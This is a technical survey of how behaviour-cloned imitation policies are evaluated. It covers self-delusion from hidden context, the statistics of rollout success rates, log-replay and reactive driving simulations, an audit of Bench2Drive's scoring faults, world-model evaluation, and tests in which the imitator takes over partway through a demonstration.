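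Vuorio and colleagues' main practical method uses recordings but also lets the imitator explore, without querying the expert. While exploring, the imitator cannot base its actions on the hidden context, so a network trained on these episodes can learn to infer the context only from how the world responds. The method then uses this network to estimate the context of each recorded demonstration and trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the situation and the estimate.

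Vuorio and colleagues tested their method on a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, on HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed, and on an Ant that had to find a hidden goal. It clearly beat ordinary cloning on all three tasks, matched DAgger on two, and came close on the third. GAIL beat cloning only on the lander, and they conclude that methods like GAIL are hard to get working well, even if they should work in theory. Their method still needs demonstrations that cover the situations the imitator will reach.

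Shao and colleagues also work from a fixed set of demonstrations, but much of their work addresses a different hidden cause. In their example, an airline's experts set ticket prices using seasonal patterns that the data leave out, while operating costs unknown to the experts also shift the prices. These costs act as noise that persists for a while, so it affects both recent history and the current price. If the noise is added to the expert's action and dies out after a known number of steps, older history is free of it, and a standard method from econometrics can use that history to remove the bias. They aim to learn the expert's average action given the recorded history. A policy that does this still uses past actions as evidence of what the expert knew, so removing the noise would not by itself prevent self-delusion in the bandit.

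### When observations make the problem small

If the observations reveal the context quickly, past actions add almost no information about it, and the conditional and interventional policies nearly coincide. For example, a cloned driver with a sensor that detects ice ahead would have little need to infer from its own speed whether the road is icy. Ortega and colleagues think many practical domains are like this. According to Vuorio and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the expert acts predictably and the world responds noisily, or when the context always affects the expert but only occasionally affects anything the imitator can observe.

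A related trade-off appears when the expert is a program with access to a simulator's hidden variables. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compared cloning such an expert with reinforcement learning without access to those variables. In simulated walking and running tasks, the better approach depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. The best expert for the task was not always the best one to imitate, and training the expert with extra noise in its movements sometimes produced a better imitator.

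Hidden context can also be the demonstrator's own plan. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built scripted demonstrators for a simulated robot arm that vary their route, speed and grip between episodes, as people do. Policies that saw the current state and chose one action at a time almost completely failed on two tasks, even with unlimited new demonstrations. Policies that committed to 25 actions at once did far better. One possible reason is that the current state doesn't show which plan is under way, so a policy choosing again at every step may keep switching plans. The other main candidate is compounding error. Park and Levine do not settle the question, but they cite a result against compounding error, where a policy that chose single actions from an old observation did as well as one that committed to several at once.

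Giving a real robot its history brings both benefits and new failures. In *BPP* (2026), robots without history behaved sensibly from moment to moment but lost track of their progress through a task. With the full history, a robot moving marshmallows sometimes made the dropping motion when its gripper was empty, and sometimes tried to grasp again after it had already succeeded. It seems to have relied more on its past motions than on the camera image, as it would under self-delusion, but simple copying of demonstrated sequences would look the same. Giving the robots only a few important moments from their history worked best on all four tasks.

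### What an informed expert never demonstrates

Even the interventional policy can only choose among actions the expert would take, and an expert who already knows the context has no reason to look for it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two doors. Opening one earns 10 points for finding gold, and opening the other loses 100 points for meeting a tiger. Anyone unsure which door is which can first listen for the tiger, giving up 1 point. The expert never listens because it already knows where the gold is.

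An imitator that copies the expert picks a door at random and scores −45 on average. If listening is perfectly reliable, an agent that listens first scores 9, ignoring the small discount for delay. Avoiding self-delusion does not help, because an imitator that correctly gives each door a probability of 1/2 has still never seen the expert listen. The paper's solution is to infer the expert's goal from the demonstrations, assume how much gathering information lowers the score, and plan using both. This requires a simulator as well as the demonstrations.

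If the expert is a trained program, its designers can prevent the gap by limiting what it knows. *RAIL* (2026) trains the expert to act only on information that the imitator will also have, which reduced the gap between them in several simulated environments. Human drivers who know the forecast cannot simply forget it, so anyone recording them would have to give the imitator the forecast too or test how it drives without it.

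## What does a rollout establish, and what can it miss?

To test how a cloned driver copes without the forecast, we have to let it drive. The average outcome over many rollouts estimates E[ Y | do(π) ], the expected outcome when the policy π acts. This doesn't require a causal graph or a list of hidden confounders, because the imitator acts without seeing the hidden context, as it will in use, and we observe the results of its own actions.

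The estimate holds only for the conditions the test samples. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, define a policy's success rate as an average over a distribution of starting states and first observations. One policy they tested, for cleaning up a spill with a two-armed robot, succeeded in 80% of 50 rollouts with a white towel and a short blue mug, as in its training scenes, but in only 28% of 50 with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. Lighting made a similar difference to whether Cowling's robot arm started moving.

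If each of the two sets of objects accounted for half of all spills, the expected success rate would be 54%. We can reweight the results this way for any mix of conditions that the rollouts covered. Importance weighting does something similar with the expert's recordings, but it also has to correct for the differences between the expert's actions and the imitator's. Reweighting can't help with a condition that never came up. A hazard present in one episode in a thousand has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 rollouts, but a test can start the imitator from a recorded moment when the hazard was present.

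### One score for three kinds of failure

Compounding error, causal confusion and self-delusion all cause failures when the imitator's own actions affect its later inputs. This happens in every rollout, so rollouts can reveal all three problems, even if nobody suspected them beforehand.

A success rate doesn't identify the causes of failures, because it counts every failed episode the same way. Suppose a car driven by an imitator stays put after the light turns green. It may have stopped at an angle that no demonstration contains, or it may be using its own zero speed as a cue to stay still. If the expert could hear sirens and the imitator can't, the imitator may also be treating its own waiting as evidence that an ambulance is coming.

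To find out which explanation is right, someone has to change one thing and run the episode again. They could straighten the car, feed the imitator a false speed, or retrain it with the siren as an input.

### How many rollouts are enough?

An imitator that succeeds in 8 rollouts out of 10 may have a true success rate well above or below 80%. The 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the observed share p̂ would be within 1.96 standard errors, where n is the number of rollouts:

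|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 8 successes in 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. It narrows to 67% to 89% for 40 in 50, and to 71% to 87% for 80 in 100. Even with 20 successes in 20, the imitator could still fail about one time in six, since *Physical AI*, using a slightly different interval, gives a lower limit of 83.2%.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than evaluating one because both success rates are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing 60% from 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Robot researchers typically run 10 to 60. In one of Snyder and colleagues' experiments with general-purpose policies, Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 attempts and OpenVLA did so in 76. They couldn't determine which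 was better with any of the tests they tried, and they estimate that it would take about 500 attempts.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every trial, and stopping once the difference looks significant, produces too many false positives. Snyder and colleagues designed a test, STEP, that allows repeated checks. The user sets a maximum number of trials and an overall false-positive limit, such as 5%, and STEP spreads that limit evenly over the trials. After each pair of trials, it stops if the success counts differ too much for equally good policies, given the false-positive risk allowed up to that point.

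Two checkpoints from one training run for folding a towel succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 rollouts each. STEP needed only 19 to 23 rollouts of each to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number allowed. The better checkpoint's held-out error was only 16% lower, which gave little indication of such a large improvement in success rate.

A more informative score can also save trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, point out that a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Their test, N-SCORE, accepts partial credit and works like a series of bets on the new policy. The stake starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it is multiplied by

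1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the trial. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore stops at 20 and declares the new policy better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight wins in a row would be enough.

On five real-robot tasks with a budget of 500 rollouts, STEP used 376 rollouts when it counted only successes, while N-SCORE used 286 with partial credit. An older method used 260 with partial credit, so the saving came from the scoring, not from N-SCORE. Partial credit measures something slightly different from the success rate, because a policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often.

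All these calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* notes that a shared setup, operator or period of continuous running can make trials correlated, in which case 50 rollouts contain less information than 50 independent ones. Several rollouts of one checkpoint are also weak evidence about its training method. On Cowling's arm, the four SmolVLA seeds differed so much in how often they started moving that their 40 rollouts are closer to four trials than to 40 as evidence about the training method.

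### When the other traffic follows a recording

A test can let the imitator act while holding part of the world fixed. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates 15 Beijing intersections in the driving simulator CARLA and uses 800 traffic scenes selected from 100 hours of roadside video. In each scene, the imitator replaces one recorded vehicle and must reach the same destination. All other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the imitator does, which is called log replay.

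In log replay, the policy π controls the recorded driver's car at every step, while all other road users follow fixed paths. Unlike in NAVSIM, the policy's steering and speed still affect the situations it faces next. Log replay can therefore reveal that a car drifts off course or keeps repeating an action, but only in traffic that does not react to the car.

A rollout in which other cars repeat their recorded movements can make an imitator look worse or better than it is. If the imitator brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If another driver gave way in the recording, that driver will give way again, even to an imitator that approaches dangerously fast.

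Yu and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They chose log replay because simulating reactions for so many road users would be slow, and because existing models of reactive traffic can be unstable at busy intersections.

Even with fixed traffic, the systems ranked differently when they drove the car than when their paths were compared. VAD had the lowest average path error, at 0.89 metres against 1.08 for UniAD, but UniAD succeeded in 47% of scenes and VAD in 35%. AD-MLP, which plans only from the car's own past motion, was worst on both measures, with a path error of 8.36 metres and success in 1% of scenes.

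In reactive simulation, software drives the other cars and lets them respond. The planning benchmark nuPlan offers both modes. Its reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration mainly from its speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. *CaRL* (2025) gives these nuPlan scores, with 100 as the maximum:

| | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
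| The human driver's recorded path | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Diffusion Planner, an imitator | 90 | 83 |
| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |

The human's recorded path is the same in both columns, but it scores 13 points lower when the traffic reacts. The human was responding to what the other drivers did that day. When IDM controls the other cars, they move differently, and the replayed path can't adjust.

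Diffusion Planner can adjust but still loses 7 points. This may be because it handles interaction badly, a weakness that log replay would hide. But IDM may cause some of the loss, since its cars sometimes react unnaturally, as *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) points out.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a network trained on recorded traffic. They also ran Diffusion Planner in eight-second simulations with several kinds of traffic. Its collision rate was 1.5% with log replay, 2.3% with IDM and 1.5% with their network, but 8.9% with a learned model that did not update its predictions as the scene changed. Since the planner was the same throughout, these differences came from the traffic.

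Peng and colleagues consider their simulated traffic realistic because its movements are statistically similar to recorded ones. That similarity is observational evidence, so it doesn't establish how the simulated drivers would respond to an imitator that did something no recorded driver had done. Because the simulated drivers are themselves imitators, they can fail in unfamiliar situations too.

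### The audit of Bench2Drive

The software that runs a test can also distort the result. *Comfortably Stuck*, an October 2026 audit by Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, found several such problems in Bench2Drive.

A rollout's result also depends on the controller, which turns a system's planned path into steering and braking. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates a second steering angle, towards a target point on the route. It uses this angle if it is smaller than the one from the planned path, or if the car is not following its plan closely. In some scenarios, this replaced the system's own steering angle in more than half of all frames. The replacement can hide compounding error by steering a drifting car back to the route, and it can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

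The target points themselves were another problem. During training they were typically 5 metres ahead of the car, but in the test they were typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 for VAD. The audit measured the effect of correcting both problems on ten routes:

| Driving score | Default test | Without the steering override | With target points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
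| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | – | – |

UniAD lost almost two thirds of its score when it had to steer on its own, while VAD's score hardly changed. The default test measured what happens under do(UniAD and controller), a different policy from UniAD alone. The last row shows a program that ignores all sensors and drives towards the target points at 5 metres a second. It scored within 5 points of both systems, so the default score on these routes was poor evidence that either could drive.

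Ten routes are a small sample, but VAD also scored higher than UniAD on the full set of 220 with both corrections, 46.2 to 37.6. UniAD had done better than VAD in DriveE2E, although Yu and colleagues trained both on their own recordings. Of the eight systems in the audit, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller, so the override did not affect the other six.

The comfort score had a separate fault. Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving. A stationary car always passed, but moving cars nearly always failed, partly because the software compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, and assumed 10 readings a second when the simulator recorded 20.

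Across the eight systems, comfort scores correlated at 0.97 with the share of time the systems were stationary. VAD and UniAD had the highest comfort scores, and each was stationary for nearly half the time. Fixing the calculations lowered the correlation to 0.66, and scoring each stretch of road instead of each second lowered it to 0.06.

The fault also made it seem that driving well required a rough ride. With the original score, more comfortable systems had lower driving scores (a correlation of −0.73). With the corrected score, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no clear relation between comfort and driving score among systems driving at similar speeds, though eight systems are too few to rule out a weak one.

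### Can simulated trials replace real ones?

Real rollouts are slow and need people to reset the scene, so researchers have begun to test robot imitators inside world models. A world model is a network trained on recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. The imitator acts on the predicted images, and the network predicts the result. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes judging such models mainly by the correlation between policies' success rates in the world model and on real robots.

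*RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in simulation and ranked them in nearly the same order as RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. The comparison took only 100 hours of GPU time, and agreement improved with more trials.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each with 90 sessions. However, its world model received a complete sequence of the policy's actions, so the policy never responded to the predicted images. If those actions came from the real sessions, they contain clues about the outcome. For example, a robot that goes back for a second grasp probably missed the first time. Predicting success from such actions is easier than predicting both what a policy will do and whether it will succeed.

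Policies score higher in several world models than they do in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated and real rollouts on four tasks, from 20 matching starting positions per task. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, but the simulated ones were slightly higher. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same bias in both of its world models, though with only five real rollouts per task and policy.

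*DreamTrue* (2026) used a conventional simulator as the reference and found that other world models sometimes showed a failed grasp as a success. Its own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

This optimism may come partly from the recordings. An expert usually closes the gripper only when the object is between its fingers, so a closed gripper in the recordings nearly always holds something. A world model that learned this association would show the object rising with the gripper even when the imitator had missed. The model in Ortega and colleagues' box game makes the same mistake when it predicts a prize in whichever box it opens.

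World models can also underestimate success. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two of them with a conventional simulator on eight policies whose success rates ranged from 29% to 85%. One model's estimates correlated with the simulator's results at 0.91 but were far too low for the best policies. It predicted success rates of 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% for policies that succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of simulated trials, so it ranked the best of the three last. The other model, PrimeSim, ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points.

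A simulator that matches real results for one set of policies may not match them for others. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. An imitator that drifts from the expert's recordings may also take the world model beyond its training data, in which case real trials are needed to check the predicted outcomes.

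## How does a test work in which the imitator takes over mid-demonstration?

A takeover test can show how an imitator handles a hazard too rare to test with ordinary rollouts. It starts from a recording of an expert dealing with that hazard. The episode follows the demonstration up to a chosen moment, called the takeover point, and the imitator chooses every action after that. The part before the takeover point is called the prefix.

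*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) describes a test of this kind, the Standardised Test Suite, built by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team. It takes place in the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms with furniture and movable objects. One player, the setter, types an instruction or a question, and another, the solver, carries it out or answers. The team trained imitators, largely by behaviour cloning, on nearly three years' worth of play between people, and tested them as solvers.

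### The procedure

1. The researchers choose recorded scenarios. They searched a month of recordings that they had kept out of training and picked ten scenarios, from easy to hard, in each of 16 categories.
2. The imitator goes through the prefix as an observer. It receives the recorded observations, and the test forces its actions to match the human solver's, whatever it would have done itself.
3. At the takeover point, the imitator gets control. This might be the moment when the setter has finished giving the instruction.
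4. The imitator acts for a fixed time, and the simulator responds to what it does. Ten such continuations of each scenario give 1,600 per imitator.
5. People watch videos of the continuations and mark the first moment of success or failure.
6. The imitator's score is the percentage of continuations that succeeded.

In one scenario, the setter asked the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle that was to the right of a yellow one. A successful imitator picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. An unsuccessful one picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a cushion.

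### Agreement with live play

The team compared the suite with live evaluation, in which a person plays the setter for five minutes at a time and judges the imitator's success. Live evaluation took about 2,200 episodes per imitator. People also gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent imitators, a bias that fixed scenarios avoid.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
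| Log probability of the recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks with automatic scoring | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |

Higher is better on all of these measures. Like other averages over a recording, log probability has the weakness that a crucial grasp counts no more than a moment when the human did nothing.

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), found that an imitator with a better log probability could perform worse. Adding practice with GAIL to cloning made the imitator worse at predicting held-out human actions, but raised its success rate, as judged by people, from 37% to 47%.

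The significance levels reported by the Interactive Agents Team imply that the correlations come from about 20 imitators. With so few, the suite's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, so its lead over the scripted tasks is uncertain. The team also notes that scenarios can be chosen to make the suite agree better with live evaluation. Anyone who does that should check the agreement again on new imitators.

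Evaluating an imitator with the suite took less than a sixth as much human time as live play, because judges can skip through a video. The suite can also test imitators that are too slow to play with a person in real time. The team's best imitator was one of these, so it had a suite score but no live-play score.

### How to read the scores

The average human annotator scored only about 73% on the same scenarios, although experts could get close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that judges had marked as failures. Annotators caused 59 of these failures, including 25 in which they never attempted the task. The other 41 were due to judging, either because the judge made a mistake or was too strict, or because the annotator's answer was ambiguous. Judging therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 27 percentage points that the average annotator lost, and an imitator that scores 73%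 has not reached the limit of what the suite can measure.

Judges were right about 90% of the time on a set of reference episodes. If they are equally accurate on successes and failures, an imitator with a true success rate of p has an expected score of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Two imitators with true rates of 60% and 70% would then have expected scores of 58% and 66%, so their ranking stays the same but the gap between them shrinks by a fifth.

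The 1,600 continuations also contain less information than 1,600 independent trials, because each scenario supplies ten of them. For a score of 60%, the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points if the trials were independent. If all ten continuations of each scenario had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 160 trials, and the standard error would be 3.9 points. The larger figure matters for predicting performance on new scenarios. Repeated continuations are more useful for comparing two imitators on these 160 scenarios, because they average out the randomness in each imitator's choices.

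### The partner who stops moving

No person is present to play the setter after the takeover, so the suite makes the setter do nothing. The imitator therefore can't get an answer to a clarifying question or hand an object to a setter who reaches for it. The team considered replaying the setter's recorded actions instead, as log replay does with traffic, but those actions are unlikely to make sense once the imitator has acted differently from the human solver.

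*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* replayed the partner's recorded actions in a test where the imitator played the solver from the beginning. The test excluded two kinds of task that depended on cooperation. On the rest, people judged the best imitator successful in 57% of episodes, compared with 59% in live play. A partner who doesn't react may therefore make little difference when the task needs little from the partner, but the comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of the excluded tasks.

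### Scenarios from play with an imitator

The Interactive Agents Team used the method again in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), this time with 162 scenarios drawn at random from games in which people playing with an imitator had tried to give it instructions it would struggle with. Each imitator under test again produced ten continuations per scenario.

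The team compared cloned imitators with one they had also trained by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on human judgements. The imitator with the extra training succeeded significantly more often and took less time. It also did better than a cloned imitator more than twice its size. In live play it succeeded 89% of the time, again doing better than the cloned imitator.

Imitators trained with reinforcement learning on the six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on the new suite. This is one reason to be wary of judging imitators by scripted tasks, since an imitator can learn to do them well without learning to do what people ask for.

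In these scenarios, an imitator was the solver during the prefix, so the takeover points include situations that imitators get into but human solvers might not. However, people tried to make the tasks hard, so a score on them does not estimate success in ordinary play.

### What a takeover test estimates

Suppose an episode has T steps, with the expert acting for the first k and the imitator for the rest. In the earlier formula for the probability of an episode, expert(aₜ | hₜ, u) then applies up to step k and π(aₜ | hₜ) applies afterwards, while the starting conditions and the world's responses stay the same. With k = 0 this is a rollout, and with k = T it is a demonstration. For one prefix, a takeover test estimates

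E[ Y | prefix, do(π) afterwards ]

We observe the prefix of the demonstration, then intervene by giving the imitator control. The intervention can't change what has already happened, so we can condition on the prefix and still ask what the intervention causes. That effect is an interventional quantity, at the second of Pearl's three levels of causation.

The expert's actions in the prefix are legitimate evidence about the hidden context u, such as which drawer holds the key, because the expert knew u when choosing them. A restored episode keeps the value u had in the recording, and averaging over many recordings with the same prefix weights each possible u correctly. In the Standardised Test Suite, the estimate also depends on a second intervention, which makes the setter idle.

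Takeover tests are related to rollouts by a simple sum. Let G(k) be the expected outcome when the expert takes the first k steps and the imitator finishes, averaged over all prefixes of that length. Then G(0) is the imitator's expected outcome in a rollout, G(T) is the expert's, and

G(T) − G(0) = [G(1) − G(0)] + [G(2) − G(1)] + … + [G(T) − G(T − 1)]

Each bracket is the benefit of letting the expert take one more step before handing over to the imitator. This is a form of the performance difference lemma, which *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* uses to argue that an imitator should first learn to act well in situations the expert visits. The proof for DAgger uses the same idea but reverses the order, so the imitator starts each episode and the expert finishes it.

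Suppose an expert completes a task 95% of the time, and an imitator completes it 40% of the time from the start but 90% of the time when it takes over from the expert halfway through. A takeover test at the halfway point would measure the 90%, which is accurate for the second half of the task but a poor guide to how the imitator would do alone.

### When takeover and rollout results disagree

Takeover and rollout results can move in opposite directions. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, restarted a simulated robot from moments at which its policy, a version of π0.5, had begun to fail, so the prefixes came from the policy's own attempts. They then trained copies of the policy in different ways and tested whether each could still finish the task.

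On 240 held-out failures, a copy of the policy that was trained to imitate human recoveries succeeded 29.4 percentage points more often than one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. From normal starting positions, however, the recovery-trained copy's success rate was 30.0 points lower than the original policy's. Li and colleagues treat this second result as exploratory, but a drop that large would matter to anyone planning to use the robot.

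Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, found a case where a policy looked safe in rollouts. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Liu and colleagues trained such models not to carry out a prohibited task and tested them in simulation. The original model, acting as the expert, began the task, and the retrained one took over either ten steps after the gripper first received a command to close or halfway from there to completion.

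One method retrained a model to return the robot to its home position instead of turning on a stove. From a normal start, the retrained model never turned the stove on. When it took over partway through a demonstration, it turned the stove on in 97.5% of episodes from the earlier takeover point and in every episode from the later one. Its training examples had interrupted the task before the robot touched the stove. From a normal start, the model also stopped early, so it never reached the situations in which it would have continued the task.

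A takeover test can also put an imitator in situations it would never reach by itself. For a prohibited task, this is the purpose of the test, since someone might order a robot to stop when it is already halfway through. For ordinary success rates, failures after a takeover matter only as much as the situations that cause them.

### When the question becomes counterfactual

A takeover test does not use anything recorded after the takeover point. If we also use that information, we are asking a counterfactual question about what would have happened in that particular episode if the imitator had taken over.

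Suppose an object slips from a firm grip with probability 0.1 and from a loose grip with probability 0.3. A simulator draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and the object slips if r is below the probability for that grip. In the recording, the expert grips firmly. We restore the simulator to the moment before the grip and let an imitator take over, and the imitator grips loosely.

| | Probability that the object slips |
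|---|---|
| With a new random number | 0.30 |
| With the recorded number, if the expert's object slipped | 1 |
| With the recorded number, if the expert's object did not slip | 0.22 |

The first row is interventional and the other two are counterfactual. If the object slipped from the expert's firm grip, r was below 0.1, so the object would certainly have slipped from a loose grip too. If it did not slip, r was between 0.1 and 1, and the chance that r was below 0.3 is 0.2/0.9. The two counterfactual answers average to 0.30 when weighted by how often each outcome occurs with the expert's grip.

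The Standardised Test Suite does not hold chance events fixed after the imitator takes over. Its simulator is slightly random and the imitator samples its actions, so ten continuations of the same scenario can have different outcomes. Their average estimates an interventional quantity, the expected outcome when the imitator takes over at that point.

To answer the counterfactual question, the simulator has to be able to store its randomness. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) does this by making the randomness an explicit variable. Changing the random seed at the start produces a new episode, whereas changing the state at a later step creates a branch that shares the original episode's past.

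*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) restores the state of every random-number generator when it replays a simulated wildfire from a saved moment. With a fixed policy, each replay is then fully determined, so two branches can differ only because of what somebody changed. The simulator still needs careful programming, because if an imitator's action makes it draw one extra random number, all later draws from the same generator shift by one place, and the branch no longer has the same chance events as the recording.

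### Snapshots and replays

To start from a takeover point, a test has to recreate the recorded situation. It can load a snapshot, a saved copy of the simulator's state at that moment, or use action replay, which restarts the episode and repeats every recorded action up to that point. Liu and colleagues used snapshots for one task, placing cream cheese, and action replay for all the others. They tested only tasks whose takeover states they could restore faithfully.

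A snapshot loads quickly but may be incomplete. When Li and colleagues restored a failure from a snapshot, they also had to reconstruct the gripper controller's state from the preceding actions. They then checked at every restart that the physical state matched the recording exactly.

Some simulators can't pass such a check. According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), the physics engine PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching, and the restored episodes drift from the originals by millimetres to centimetres. This affects many takeover points, because they come just after a grasp. Restoring the physical state may not be enough either. In one benchmark, the program that decides whether the robot succeeded uses how far the robot was told to open its gripper, which is not part of the physical state.

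The paper therefore rebuilds each scene from the random seed and replays the whole episode, which reproduces the recording exactly. It also has to record changes that the benchmark's own code makes between physics steps and repeat them at the right moments. *RoboRecover* (2026) also uses action replay, so that different policies can start from the same situation partway through a task.

Action replay can fail if anything differs at the start, because the recorded actions don't adjust. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replays the movements of real robots in a simulator and reports that a slight error in an object's position can change the timing of contact and turn a success into a failure. It therefore shifts the objects by up to a centimetre, or rotates them, and tries again until the replay succeeds, for at most eight attempts. This is reasonable for producing simulated versions of successful episodes.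 In a takeover test, however, it would start the imitator from a situation that resembles the recorded one but favours success.

Software can also be hard to replay. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reran the recorded commands of programs that had tried to fix bugs, and 70 of 94 recordings replayed exactly. Most mismatches came from commands that print something different each time, such as a random token. The researchers dropped those recordings because continuing from a different state would no longer test the recorded history. Dropping them is safer than patching them, but it limits the results to episodes that can be replayed.

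The test must also restore the imitator's memory. The Standardised Test Suite does this by showing the imitator the whole prefix. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a collection of saved robot failures, stores the events before each failure for policies that use them. Without that history, a policy with memory has to choose its first action as though the episode had just begun, even though the robot's arm is already in mid-air. If it then fails, the cause might be the missing history rather than anything the policy would do in use.

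## Which causal mistakes does a takeover reveal, and which does it hide?

Even if a test restores the robot's state and the imitator's memory exactly, the expert still took every action in the prefix. Swamy and colleagues point out that a behaviour-cloned policy acts at every step as though the expert had taken all the previous actions. In a rollout, this assumption is false from the second action onwards, but in a takeover test it is true at the takeover point and becomes less accurate with each action the imitator takes.

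If the imitator takes over for only one action, it acts on a history the expert produced, as it does when its held-out error is measured. A takeover at the first step is a full rollout. Between these extremes, the later the imitator takes over, the less time it has to act on a history it made itself, so the test can hide mistakes that such a history would expose.

### Self-delusion after an informative prefix

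Suppose the expert takes the first k actions and the imitator takes the rest. In the earlier notation, where u is the hidden context, the imitator's belief about u should be proportional to

P(u) × ∏ expert(aᵢ | hᵢ, u) for steps 1 to k × ∏ world(oᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ, aᵢ, u) for every step so far

A self-deluding imitator updates its belief with the expert term for every step, even the steps it took itself. Its belief is correct at the takeover point, but after ten of its own actions, the belief contains ten expert terms that should not be there.

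We can calculate how much the prefix helps in the five-armed bandit, where the expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time. The table shows the chance that a cloned imitator's next pull is the best arm, using the reward rates from Ortega and colleagues.

| Pulls so far | If the expert made them | If the imitator made them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

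The imitator is right to treat the expert's pulls as evidence about the best arm. On average, each one multiplies the odds of the best arm against any particular other arm by about 3.6, so the typical odds are about 600 to 1 after five pulls. After ten expert pulls, the imitator will rarely start with a wrong belief. It will still count its own pulls as evidence, but they will now support a true belief. In a takeover test at that point, it would do about as well as the expert, even though some of its full rollouts would stay on a losing arm.

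A short expert prefix can even make the wrong imitator look better. An imitator that learned through counterfactual teaching doesn't treat past actions as evidence, which is correct in a rollout but wastes the information in the expert's actions. After one pull by the expert, this imitator's next pull is right with probability 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the self-deluding imitator.

Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed action and the same action chosen by the model as two different symbols. With three binary variables, this gives 64 possible histories instead of 8, and the model has to learn the correct prediction for each. Cloning covers histories in which the expert took every action, and counterfactual teaching covers those in which the imitator did. A takeover test produces histories that mix expert and imitator actions, which neither kind of training covers.

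### One frame before braking and one frame after

The result of a takeover can depend on a single frame for the driver that brakes whenever the dashboard light is on. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian from frame 101 to 150, the light is on from frame 102 to 151.

| Takeover at frame | Light | What the imitator does |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Off | Never brakes for the pedestrian |
| 102 | On | Brakes, and never releases the brake |
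| 151 | On | Brakes after the pedestrian has gone, and never moves off |
| 152 | Off | Drives on normally |

At frame 102, the expert's first press of the brake has already turned on the light. The imitator then keeps the light on by braking, and the car stops in time. The imitator passes if the test ends there, but fails if the car must also drive on once the road is clear.

Taking over once before and once after the expert changes action can therefore expose this mistake when either takeover alone might miss it. The two situations also differ slightly in other ways, since the car has begun to slow down by frame 102. To rule out those differences, a tester can restore frame 102 in a simulator and switch off only the light. If the imitator no longer brakes, the light was causing it to brake.

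The same approach would work for an imitator that repeats its last action from memory. If it takes over just after the expert starts to turn, it has a correct action to copy, but if it takes over one step earlier, it has to start the turn itself.

### Drift and the failure to start

Compounding error develops over time, and a takeover leaves less time for it. A takeover also starts the imitator exactly on the expert's path, however far the imitator would have drifted by then. The imitator that slips at 1% of steps and never recovers is expected to take about 37 wrong steps in a full run of 100. If it takes over after the expert's first 50 steps, the expected number is 11, and after 90 steps it is about 0.5.

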